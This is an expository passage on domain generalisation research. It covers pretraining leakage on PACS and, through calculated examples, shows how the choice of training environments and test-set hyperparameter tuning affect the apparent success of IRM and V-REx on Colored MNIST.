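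They found the largest gain on sketches, where texture helps least. A ResNet-18 (a mid-sized convolutional network) reached 79.9% on sketches when the borrowed textures came from the other training styles, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 77.8%. With AlexNet, the figures were 71.2% and 66.7%. On photographs, the ResNet-18 gained only 0.2 points over the best earlier method, and AlexNet scored slightly below it.

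Comparing environments contributed little to this success. Textures from a separate collection of paintings gave almost the same average accuracy as textures from the other training styles (both about 84.6% with ResNet-18). Textures from other pictures in the same style still gave 83.5%, above the 81.8% of the best earlier method. The method relied on the researchers knowing that texture would change and shape would not. Randomly recolouring the digits of Colored MNIST would work for the same reason, but only for someone who already knew that colour was the misleading cue. In tests on images with conflicting shape and texture, the stylised training improved the networks' recognition of shape but left their recognition of texture largely unchanged, so a higher score on sketches did not mean that they had discarded texture.

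### What the network learned from ImageNet

PACS is too small to train a modern network from random weights, so researchers start from a network pretrained on a larger dataset. Li and colleagues used one pretrained on ImageNet, and most later work did the same with newer networks. This complicates the claim that the hidden style is new to the network. A network tested on PACS photographs trains on paintings, cartoons and sketches within the benchmark, but it was already pretrained on more than a million labelled photographs.

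In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on three PACS styles in two ways. Linear probing changes only the last layer, so the network has to rely on features it learned from ImageNet. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so the network can learn new features from the three styles.

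| Hidden style | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.7 | 97.4 | −0.3 |
| Art painting | 71.8 | 86.1 | +14.3 |
| Cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 | +26.6 |
| Sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 | +31.2 |

Training on the other three styles did not improve accuracy on photographs, where the network's 97% is a result of pretraining. On sketches, fine-tuning added 31 points, so the training environments did contribute. The gain was larger for styles less similar to ImageNet. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure that is larger for less similar sets of images, was 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches. The PACS average therefore combines one style that gained nothing from fine-tuning with three that gained varying amounts.

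Yu and colleagues call the effect leakage of test information and propose two changes. The first is to start from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With self-supervised weights, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning in their experiments. On OfficeHome, another dataset of objects in several styles, linear probing averaged 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3% with one such method, compared with 67.9% and 65.5% with ordinary ImageNet weights. They interpret this as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that self-supervised features are harder for a single layer to use. The network has also still been trained on ImageNet's photographs.

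For further support, they ranked ten methods under each kind of pretraining and compared each ranking with one from training on larger datasets from random weights. The rank correlation was 0.26 for ordinary pretraining and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two self-supervised versions. The difference is in the expected direction, but with ten methods a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level.

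Yu and colleagues' second proposal is to test each trained model on several hidden environments at once, because hyperparameters that suit one test environment by luck are less likely to suit two or three. They compared choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy with choosing them by training-environment validation on one half of NICO++, a dataset of photographs in six settings. Choosing by test accuracy raised the average by 1.26 points when each test environment had its own hyperparameters, but by only 0.72 points when three environments shared the same ones. PACS has too few styles to hide several at once, so they continued to hide one at a time.

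The new protocol reordered the overall rankings. With one type of self-supervised weights, a method called Fishr fell from third place to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second. On PACS itself, the scores moved less:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Vision transformer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 85.8 ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.7 ± 0.5 |
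| RSC | 85.2 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 1.9 | 86.8 ± 0.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.6 | 88.1 ± 0.3 |

SWAD came first in all three columns. It averages the network's weights over part of the training run and includes no penalty for differences between environments. IRM scored below ERM in all three, so leakage from ImageNet labels does not explain IRM's poor results on PACS.

### Networks that have seen the web

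Pretraining on web data raises the same problem for the other three styles. CLIP networks learn to match images with their captions, typically from 400 million pairs or more. They can then classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Captioned images from the web include many drawings and paintings, so CLIP's strong results on these may not show that it generalises to unseen styles.

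Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images or renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics) and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of a 200-million-image web collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions. In ImageNet, at least 0.4% were, or about 5,000 images, so networks pretrained on ImageNet had also seen more than just photographs.

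Earlier work removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still performed well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that this did not remove the style, since at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, its accuracy on renditions was noticeably lower. They tested on variants of ImageNet and on DomainNet, not on PACS, but the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS are renditions in the same sense.

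In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared a range of methods on PACS, all starting from the same CLIP network. They also divided the test images by how well CLIP matched each one to the text of its correct label before fine-tuning. They left out images with very low match scores, which were often mislabelled, and the few with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text.

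| Training after CLIP | All of PACS | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 98.5 | 81.4 |
| ERM | 85.2 | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| CORAL | 83.2 | 84.3 | 74.1 |
| CLIPood | 96.8 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| MIRO + MPA | 97.2 | 98.1 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test style | 97.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 |

CLIP scored 97.0% without training on any PACS images. ERM lowered this by almost 12 points, to about the level of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across environments, lowered it further. Each method ran with the settings its developers recommended, so a gentler form of ERM might have lowered accuracy less. CLIPood and MIRO keep the network close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages its weights over training. On the full dataset, these methods succeed mostly by preserving what CLIP had learned in pretraining. The best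 combination scored 0.2 points higher than the original network.

That combination's 97.2% is the highest PACS average in the comparison, and it equals the score of a network that had trained on the test style as well. Five of the methods and combinations score between 96.4% and 97.2%. Scores on the full dataset still separate methods that preserve pretrained features from methods that do not, but the top scores are too close together to give much basis for ranking the best methods.

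The poorly matched images leave more room for improvement. Teterwak and colleagues conclude from their five datasets that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise, but the results on PACS are somewhat better. On the poorly matched images, the best combination beat the untouched network by 6.4 points, so it learned something useful from the training styles, but it remained 5.1 points behind the network trained on the test style. Researchers who start from a different pretrained network would have to select these images again, because the selection depends on what that network learned in pretraining.

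## How can the choice of environments make a spurious feature look causal?

IRM and V-REx discard features based on comparisons between training environments, so the result depends on the environments the dataset's designer supplied. On Colored MNIST, small changes to the training environments can make colour pass a test of invariance or make shape fail one.

### Five pairs of training environments

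A feature passes the test if it predicts the label in the same way in both training environments. For the usual loss functions, Arjovsky and colleagues reduce IRM's constraint to a condition on probabilities:

$$P^{1}\big(y=1 \mid \Phi(x)=h\big) \;=\; P^{2}\big(y=1 \mid \Phi(x)=h\big) \quad\text{for every value } h \text{ that occurs in both environments.}$$

The table applies this condition to the standard dataset and to four altered versions. The figures are calculated, not taken from training runs, and assume equally large environments, a network that identifies every digit correctly, and evenly split labels except where noted. Shape means the digit group, 0–4 or 5–9. The last column gives the best passing rule's expected accuracy in the usual test environment, which has 25% label noise and 10% colour agreement.

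| Training environments | Label 1, given a digit 5–9 | Label 1, given red | What passes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% | Shape | 75% |
| Equal colour agreement | 75% / 75% | 90% / 90% | Shape, colour, and both together | 10% |
| Varying label noise | 75% / 85% | 90% / 90% | Colour | 10% |
| Resampled labels | 75% / 92% | 80% / 97% | Nothing | – |
| Separate palettes | 75% / 75% | No shade of red in common | Shape, colour, and both together | 10% |

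In the standard version of Colored MNIST, a rule that uses both colour and shape fails the invariance test, because a red digit from the group 5–9 has the label 1 with probability 92.3% in one environment and 96.4% in the other. Shape is the only informative feature that passes, as the designers intended.

### When colour is equally reliable everywhere

If colour instead agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, the two environments have the same distribution, and every feature passes IRM's invariance test. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that passes, and this predictor uses colour. It also uses shape to adjust its confidence, but its decision always follows the colour, because even a red digit from 0–4 has the label 1 with probability 75%. Accuracy is 90% in training and 10% in the test environment.

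ERM finds the same predictor. That predictor's invariance penalty is already zero, so raising $\lambda$ changes nothing. Adding more images, or ten more environments with 90% colour agreement, would not change anything either. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random subsets of one dataset provide no diversity.

Even a small difference between the environments is enough in theory to reveal that colour is spurious, but it may be too small in practice. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the best rule that uses colour alone has an IRMv1 penalty about 65 times as large as it would with 89% and 90%. With the closer pair, an experimenter would need a correspondingly larger $\lambda$ to discourage the model from relying on colour.

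### When label noise varies

Suppose that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments, but the annotators are more careful in the second, so 25% of the labels are flipped in the first and only 15% in the second. A digit from 5–9 then has the label 1 with probability 75% in the first environment and 85% in the second. Shape therefore fails the invariance test, while colour passes because its agreement with the label is the same in both. Using both features also fails, because the probability that a red digit from 5–9 has the label 1 rises from 96.4% to 98.1%, so the only informative predictor that passes uses colour alone.

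V-REx, which compares losses across environments, also favours colour. The best colour rule has a cross-entropy loss of 0.325 in both environments, so the variance of its loss is zero. A shape rule fitted to the pooled data has a loss of 0.570 where the labels are noisier and 0.431 where they are cleaner, so V-REx penalises it. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performed poorly on linear regression tasks in which label noise differed between environments. IRM did better on those tasks, because extra noise in a numerical label need not change the label's average. With a binary label, a different flip rate always changes the average, so IRM loses this advantage.

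An invariance method can even do worse than ERM here. Suppose shape agrees with the label in 85% of images in one environment and 95% in the other, while colour agrees with it in 80% of images in both. ERM follows shape, which is right in 90% of the pooled images. Exact IRM rejects shape because its agreement varies, and keeps colour. In a new environment with 10% label noise and the colours reversed, so that colour agrees with the label in 20% of images, ERM would still be 90% accurate and IRM would be 20% accurate.

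None of this contradicts the theory behind IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues require the average label, given its causes, to be the same in every environment, and a change in the flip rate breaks that requirement. But the training data do not reveal the violation. If one binary feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, while a second agrees 90% of the time in both, a learner cannot tell from these figures that the unstable feature is the digit. The same figures could describe a dataset in which the digit is the stable feature and color the unstable one, and there IRM would work as intended.

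### When one environment has more positive labels

Collectors often gather classes in different proportions. Suppose that the environment with 90% colour agreement is resampled until 80% of its final labels are 1. The resampling does not alter the digits within each class, so 75% of the images labelled 1 still show a digit from 5–9, and 25% of those labelled 0 do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label 1 given such a digit becomes

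$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.75}{0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.60}{0.65} \approx 0.92,$$

compared with 0.75 in the other environment. For the digits 0–4 the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.57, so even for them the better guess is now 1. Shape fails. Colour fails too, and so does every combination of the two. A predictor that ignores the image also fails, since the best constant prediction is 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 in the other.

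Other definitions of invariance would keep shape. Conditional domain adaptation compares the distribution of shapes within each class, which is the same in both environments. The symmetric shape rule, which assigns its answer a probability of 75% for either digit group, has equal losses in both environments, so V-REx does not penalize it. Its IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because the dummy classifier can only scale the output and cannot shift it towards the more common label. An analyst who regards the class proportions as an accident of how the data were collected can also weight the classes equally in each environment, which restores the 75% probability.

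Resampling by digit has a different effect. When Krueger and colleagues varied the share of digits 0–4 between the training environments, a digit from 5–9 kept its 75% chance of the label 1. Shape therefore still passes the exact test, but IRM never beat chance on the test environment in a random search over 340 hyperparameter combinations at one strong level of imbalance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of the trials.

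### When the environments have no colours in common

The condition compares only values that occur in both environments. Suppose the two environments use different shades of red and green, and colour still agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A classifier can then assign label 1 a probability of 80% for the first shade of red and 90% for the second, which is optimal in both environments. Because the environments have no shades in common, colour satisfies the condition even though its reliability varies.

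V-REx can still detect the difference, because following colour gives an error rate of 20% in one environment and 10% in the other. Krueger and colleagues built this dataset with an adjustable overlap between the shades. With the hyperparameters of the original IRM experiment, V-REx outperformed IRM. In their random search at a small overlap, V-REx beat chance in 2.0% of the trials and IRM in none. The exact test would still reject colour at that overlap, so IRM failed there partly because small, rarely observed differences are hard to estimate.

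### Where the link between colour and label comes from

In the original dataset the label determines the colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, built three more versions in which the link arises differently:

- In the selection version, the labels contain no noise and the colours are random. The designers then keep an image with a high probability if its colour matches its label and with a low probability otherwise, or the reverse in the test environment.
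- In the confounded version, 25% of the labels are flipped, and the colour depends on whether a flip occurred. The flip is a confounder, a common cause of the label and the colour.
- In the hybrid version, the colour follows the label with probability 80% and the flip with probability 20%.

They trained multilayer perceptrons on two environments and tested them on a third in which the link was reversed. They repeated each experiment ten times and chose IRM's penalty weight by training-environment validation. The table gives error rates, and its last column shows the lowest error possible for a rule that uses shape alone.

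| Source of the link | ERM, 1,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images | Perfect shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 47.3 | 8.2 | 42.8 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Label (original design) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 32.8 | 25 |
| Confounding | 65.2 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 44.9 | 25 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 32.8 | 25 |

ERM solved only the selection version, where its error fell steadily as the training set grew. On the other versions, it did worse than guessing at every training set size. IRM also needed a lot of data. On the original design, its error was no better than ERM's with 5,000 training images. Its error was 60.4% with 10,000 images and 49.6% with 30,000.

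According to the theory of Ahuja and colleagues, ERM's success depends on whether the probability of the label given the whole image is the same in every environment. This probability is constant in the selection version, because the digit determines the label and colour adds nothing. ERM and IRM then approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. In the original design the probability changes, since a green 7 usually has the label 0 in training and almost always has the label 1 in the test environment. More data from the training environments only brings ERM closer to a rule that is wrong for the test environment.

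The causal stories matter less than they appear to in the table. Flipping a quarter of the labels in the selection version and then selecting on the final label gives exactly the distribution of the original Colored MNIST. ERM therefore succeeded because the labels had no noise, not because of selection.

Swapping the two colours on every digit from 5–9 turns the original dataset into the confounded version, so a learner that could already read the digits would find the two equally hard. IRM's error was nevertheless 12 points higher on the confounded version. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that removing correlations produced by confounding may take more samples. Since the two datasets contain the same information, the extra difficulty must come from how a network learns from the images. A likely reason is that colour predicts almost nothing by itself in the confounded version and becomes useful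 only in combination with the digit.

### How many environments a linear model needs

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature with two values, but a photograph may have many spurious features, such as the background, the lighting and the framing. A combination of these can look causal across the training environments even when each one alone does not. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments a linear model needs to exclude all the spurious features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

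In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the learner observes a mixture of two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The symbol $\mathcal{N}$ denotes a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and $I$ indicates that the features within a group vary independently for a given label. The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$.

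Suppose two spurious features, background and lighting, each have variance 1. Their strengths $\mu_e$ are 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second. Neither feature passes the invariance test alone, because each is more strongly tied to the label in one country than in the other. Their sum passes because it has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both countries. It also classifies 98.3% of the training examples correctly, whereas an invariant feature with strength 1 and variance 1 would classify 84% correctly. In a third country where the strengths are $-2$ and $-1$, the sum would classify 1.7% of examples correctly.

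Training on another environment can show that the sum is spurious, but only if the sum relates to $y$ differently there. Strengths of 1 and 1 lower the mean of the sum to $2y$, so the sum fails, but strengths of 1.5 and 1.5 keep the mean at $3y$, so it still passes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general rule for $E$ training environments and $d_e$ spurious features. If $E > d_e$, then apart from exceptional coincidences, every informative linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent (no environment's means can be written as a weighted sum of the others'), some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor. This happens because each environment imposes one equation on the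 weights of the spurious features, and with too few equations, some combination of those features always satisfies them all. Under a further condition on how informative the spurious features are, a predictor that uses only those features can outperform the invariant one in training, as the sum does in the example.

This count is lower than the earlier one by Arjovsky and colleagues, which could require about nineteen environments for ten input features. If five of the ten are spurious, six environments are enough. The requirement is still hard to meet for images, where the number of spurious features is unknown and probably much larger than the number of environments. PACS, for example, offers three training environments at a time.

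For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one near the training data and like ERM elsewhere. With a hundred spurious dimensions, one version differs from the invariant predictor on at most about four in a million training inputs, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like ERM on almost every input, and it can be wrong almost every time if the spurious correlations are reversed. This proves that a small penalty does not guarantee generalisation, but not that training would find such a predictor. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets a representation memorise where each one lies.

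### Why two environments suffice for one colour

With a single spurious feature, the rule $E > d_e$ requires at least two environments. Colored MNIST has binary features, not normal ones, so the theorem does not apply directly, but Kamath and colleagues prove a matching result. They reduce each image to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour. If label noise is the same everywhere, any two environments in which colour agrees with the label at different rates have the same invariant predictors as the full range of environments. These are a predictor that uses shape and one that ignores the image.

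Only four combinations of digit group and colour exist. When how often colour agrees with the label changes, the probability of the label changes for each combination. A representation can cancel this change by merging the red and green versions of the same digit group, which leaves only shape information. It can also merge combinations whose changes are equal and opposite, but the resulting groups have the label 1 half the time, so they are useless for prediction.

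This result assumes access to the exact probabilities. In a finite sample, label noise differs slightly between environments by chance, so even shape is not exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments that have 25% label noise and colour flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. When they changed the noise rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and the colour flip rates by similar amounts, an exact version of IRM with a linear classifier returned the predictor that does not use the image. Deviations of half a percentage point are realistic, since the standard error of the noise rate with 30,000 images is 0.25 percentage points. A finite penalty weight allows for such differences, but the experimenter has to choose one that is low enough to permit chance variation in shape and high enough to penalise real variation in colour.

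The unobserved environments also have to resemble the observed ones in some systematic way. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments in which the probabilities vary continuously with one number between 0 and 1. Even if a learner has every environment from 0 to 0.25, a predictor that is invariant there can fail on the rest of the range. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the number, which is a stronger smoothness condition, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, then invariance across almost any two environments guarantees invariance across the whole range. Colored MNIST meets the smoothness condition because only one flip rate changes between its environments, but nobody can verify that photographs from different countries meet it.

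Even after finding all the right invariant predictors, a method must still choose among them. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that are each invariant on their own but cannot be combined into a better invariant predictor. The first feature's loss is always 0.47, and the second's is $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second feature, although its loss is higher wherever $\theta$ is positive. The losses differ by at most 0.03, but the example shows that the training environments also determine how invariant features are ranked.

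### Splitting one dataset in two ways

Many datasets come without recorded environments, so an analyst has to divide the examples into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues caution that splitting on arbitrary variables can produce diverse environments but destroy the invariance of interest. In the standard Colored MNIST, for example, two splits of the same pooled training images lead to opposite conclusions.

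| Rule for splitting the pooled images | Shape agreement | Colour agreement | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the colour match the label? | 75% / 75% | 100% / 0% | Shape |
| Does the digit group match the label? | 100% / 0% | 85% / 85% | Colour |

Both splits use the labels, and both produce environments that differ as much as possible in one feature. Splitting on the label itself would be worse, because one environment would contain only examples labeled 1 and the other only examples labeled 0. No feature could then have the same relationship to the label in both environments.

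Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, automate the choice of split. Their method, EIIL, is intended for data without useful environment labels, for example when a developer wants a model to be fair to demographic groups that nobody recorded. It has two stages:

1. Train a reference model, normally by ERM. Then assign each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, and adjust these probabilities so that the reference model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible.
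2. Train an invariance method such as IRM on the inferred environments.

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a later account of the method, describes the first stage as a search for the environments that maximally violate the principle of invariant learning.

On Colored MNIST, an ERM reference model relies on colour. The split that exposes this most strongly puts the images the model classifies correctly in one environment and those it misclassifies in the other, which is close to the first split in the table. Under this split, shape passes the invariance test and colour fails it. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), which studies learning from environments that arrive one after another, found that inferred environments worked about as well as the original hand-made ones. With IRMv1, test accuracy was 68.0% with inferred environments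 and 67.5% with hand-made ones, a difference well within the run-to-run variation the paper reports.

EIIL depends on the reference model classifying by colour. If the reference model classified by shape, its errors would be the images with flipped labels. EIIL would then produce something close to the second split, and IRM would discard shape and keep colour. In a follow-up experiment, Creager and colleagues found that the inferred environments were useful only when the reference model relied on the spurious feature. EIIL therefore doesn't need to know the environments, but it assumes that ordinary training favours the misleading feature. This assumption holds on Colored MNIST, but it would fail if colour agreed with the label in fewer than 75% of the training images.

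### Why pooled data cannot settle the question

No cleverer way of splitting the data can remove the need for such an assumption. Consider two possible histories of the same pooled dataset, each with two hidden environments of equal size:

| Hidden history | Shape agreement | Colour agreement | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour varies | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% | Shape |
| Label noise varies | 70% / 80% | 85% / 85% | Colour |

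Under either history, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the pooled images, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. Overall, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Because the two histories produce the same distribution of images and labels, any method that receives only the pooled data must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them, however many images there are and however large the network is.

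Information from outside the pooled data can distinguish the two histories. A record of where each image came from would show which agreement rate varied. Without such a record, an analyst could relabel a sample from each source to estimate how often its annotators make mistakes. An error rate of 25% at every source would rule out the second history and give the analyst a reason to keep shape.

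## Does a good score on Colored MNIST show that a method learned the invariant feature?

A score near 75% in the reversed environment shows that a trained network makes little use of colour to classify images, but not that the training objective caused this. The score also depends on how the experimenters scheduled the training and chose among the trained networks. The remaining doubts are therefore about the method rather than the standard environments, which are adequate because shape is the only informative feature in them that passes the exact invariance test.

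### Colored MNIST as two bits

Kamath and colleagues examined the objectives without a neural network, using the two-bit version of the dataset. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_1$ stands for the digit group and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, the label noise. $X_2$ stands for the colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, the colour flip rate. The standard training environments are $(\alpha, \beta) = (0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, and the test environment is $(0.25, 0.9)$.

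A predictor is a list of four outputs, one for each combination of shape and colour. The sign of each output gives the class, and its size gives the confidence. The table shows the outputs when shape indicates $+1$. The outputs for $-1$ are the same with the signs reversed. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label.

| Predictor | Output when colour agrees with shape | Output when colour contradicts shape | Loss in the test environment |
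|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.985 |
| Exact IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

ERM follows colour whenever the two cues conflict, so it is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation between colour and label reverses. Exact IRM ignores colour. On the standard problem, IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, finds the same predictor as exact IRM when its penalty weight $\lambda$ is very large.

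### A case where the penalty increases the use of colour

Kamath and colleagues then lowered the label noise to 10% and set the training flip rates to 0.2 and 0.25. Shape now predicts the label correctly in 90% of the training images and colour in less than 80%, so the problem looks easier. The table lists their predictors and the losses calculated from the predictors' outputs.

| Predictor | Output, colour agrees with shape | Output, colour contradicts shape | Loss, $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.9$ |
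|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the reversed environment, where their own outputs give 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. Changing an image's colour shifts IRMv1's output by 0.66 and ERM's by 0.49. As Kamath and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from zero, the solution moved smoothly from the ERM predictor to the IRMv1 predictor and relied more and more on colour.

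This happens because the dummy classifier in IRMv1 can only rescale the output. Exact IRM is stricter because it allows any reinterpretation of the outputs, so each output value has to correspond to the same average label in every environment. The IRMv1 predictor violates this condition. Among images where the cues conflict and shape indicates $+1$, the average label is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, while the output is 0.29 in both. The predictor is underconfident on these images and slightly overconfident where the cues agree, and the two errors cancel in the penalty.

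More environments would not help. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied Kamath and colleagues with a short derivation of the reason. Write the predictor as $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$. The penalty in an environment is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2.$$

Only $b$ changes between environments. The terms containing $b$ cancel if $w_2 = 0$, which gives the shape rule (or the constant 0), or if $2a\,w_1 = 1$. In the second case the rest of the equation gives

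$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

and the penalty is then zero at every possible colour flip rate. With 10% label noise, $w_1$ is 0.625 and $w_2$ is 0.331 or −0.331. The positive solution has a lower training loss than the shape rule as long as the training flip rates average less than about 0.28. Since neither predictor incurs a penalty, no value of $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 prefer the shape rule.

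The extra solutions exist only when label noise is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. Kamath and colleagues found the same failure under the logistic loss, which is common for classifiers, when the noise was below 7.7%. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so a good score there doesn't show whether a method has this problem. A developer who saw IRMv1 succeed on Colored MNIST and then applied it to a dataset with cleaner labels could get a model that depends more on the spurious feature than an ordinarily trained model would.

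Accuracy would not reveal the problem either. The outputs of all three predictors in the second table have the same sign as the shape bit, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in confidence, which matters if someone uses the outputs as probabilities, for example to decide which cases to send to a human.

V-REx would handle this case correctly with a strong enough penalty. The shape rule has the same loss in both training environments, while the colour-dependent predictor's losses differ by 0.017. By direct calculation, the V-REx objective is lower for the shape rule than for that predictor once the penalty weight exceeds about 600. But V-REx fails when label noise varies between environments, so it is not the better method in general.

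Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a nonlinear predictor that has a tiny penalty but behaves like ERM far from the training data. Their counterexample relied on environments that barely overlap. In the two-bit problem, every combination of shape and colour occurs in every environment, yet IRMv1 still fails, even with exact probabilities and a perfect optimiser. The failure therefore comes from how IRMv1 approximates IRM.

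### How the 2019 networks were trained

Real networks add a further complication, because training may stop well short of the predictor that minimises the objective. In the original experiment, training ran for 501 steps, each using all the training images. Kamath and colleagues list the ranges from which the hyperparameters came:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Units in each hidden layer | 64 to 511 |
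| Learning rate | about 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Weight of the penalty on large parameters | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Steps before the invariance penalty rises | 50 to 250 |
| $\lambda$ before the rise | 1 |
| $\lambda$ after the rise | 100 to 1,000,000 |

A run therefore starts with a weak penalty and switches abruptly to a strong one for 251 to 451 steps. The delay may be meant to stop the network from getting stuck outputting 0 for every image. That useless solution has no penalty, because rescaling 0 changes nothing, so a very strong penalty from the first step could keep the network there. A short period close to ERM lets the network learn some features first, probably including colour.

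Stopping early may matter for a similar reason, because chance differences in label noise between environments give even a predictor that uses only shape a small penalty. When Kamath and colleagues imitated such differences in the two-bit model, low values of $\lambda$ gave nearly the same predictors as before, but beyond a certain value the solution jumped to a predictor that always outputs 0. A network trained for long enough with $\lambda$ near a million might also end up with a constant output of 0. The 66.9% that IRM scored in 2019 is therefore a result for the objective combined with a particular starting point, switch and stopping time.

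### Test accuracy played a part in the choice

Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they chose the hyperparameters for Colored MNIST. They explain the choice of $\lambda$ only for their synthetic experiments, and they do not mention the switch in $\lambda$. They published their code, so others can repeat the runs.

Kamath and colleagues, who thank the IRM paper's four authors for discussions, report that the 2019 team trained IRM networks with randomly drawn hyperparameters and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment was highest. A network that uses colour as the training data suggest has its lowest accuracy in the test environment, so this rule favoured networks that did not rely on colour, which is the behaviour the experiment was supposed to demonstrate. The team set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily, which Kamath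 and colleagues consider a significant advantage for IRM.

Krueger and colleagues also acknowledge tuning on the test set, in the caption of their Colored MNIST results in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. The 2019 IRM paper does not state how many networks the team tried, how widely their scores varied, or why training stopped at 501 steps. The ±2.5 points beside IRM's score measures variation between ten runs, not between the networks the team tried.

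Selection explains only part of the result. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with squared loss, drawing hyperparameters from the same ranges, and looked at all the networks instead of only the best one. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM on the standard problem, though it did not quite match the ideal shape rule. The penalty therefore reduces reliance on colour under many hyperparameter settings.

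However, the network with the lowest IRMv1 training objective, with $\lambda$ fixed at a million for the comparison, had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0. If low values of the objective reliably produced shape-based prediction, this network should have been one of the best. Part of the original success must have come from using test accuracy to choose the network.

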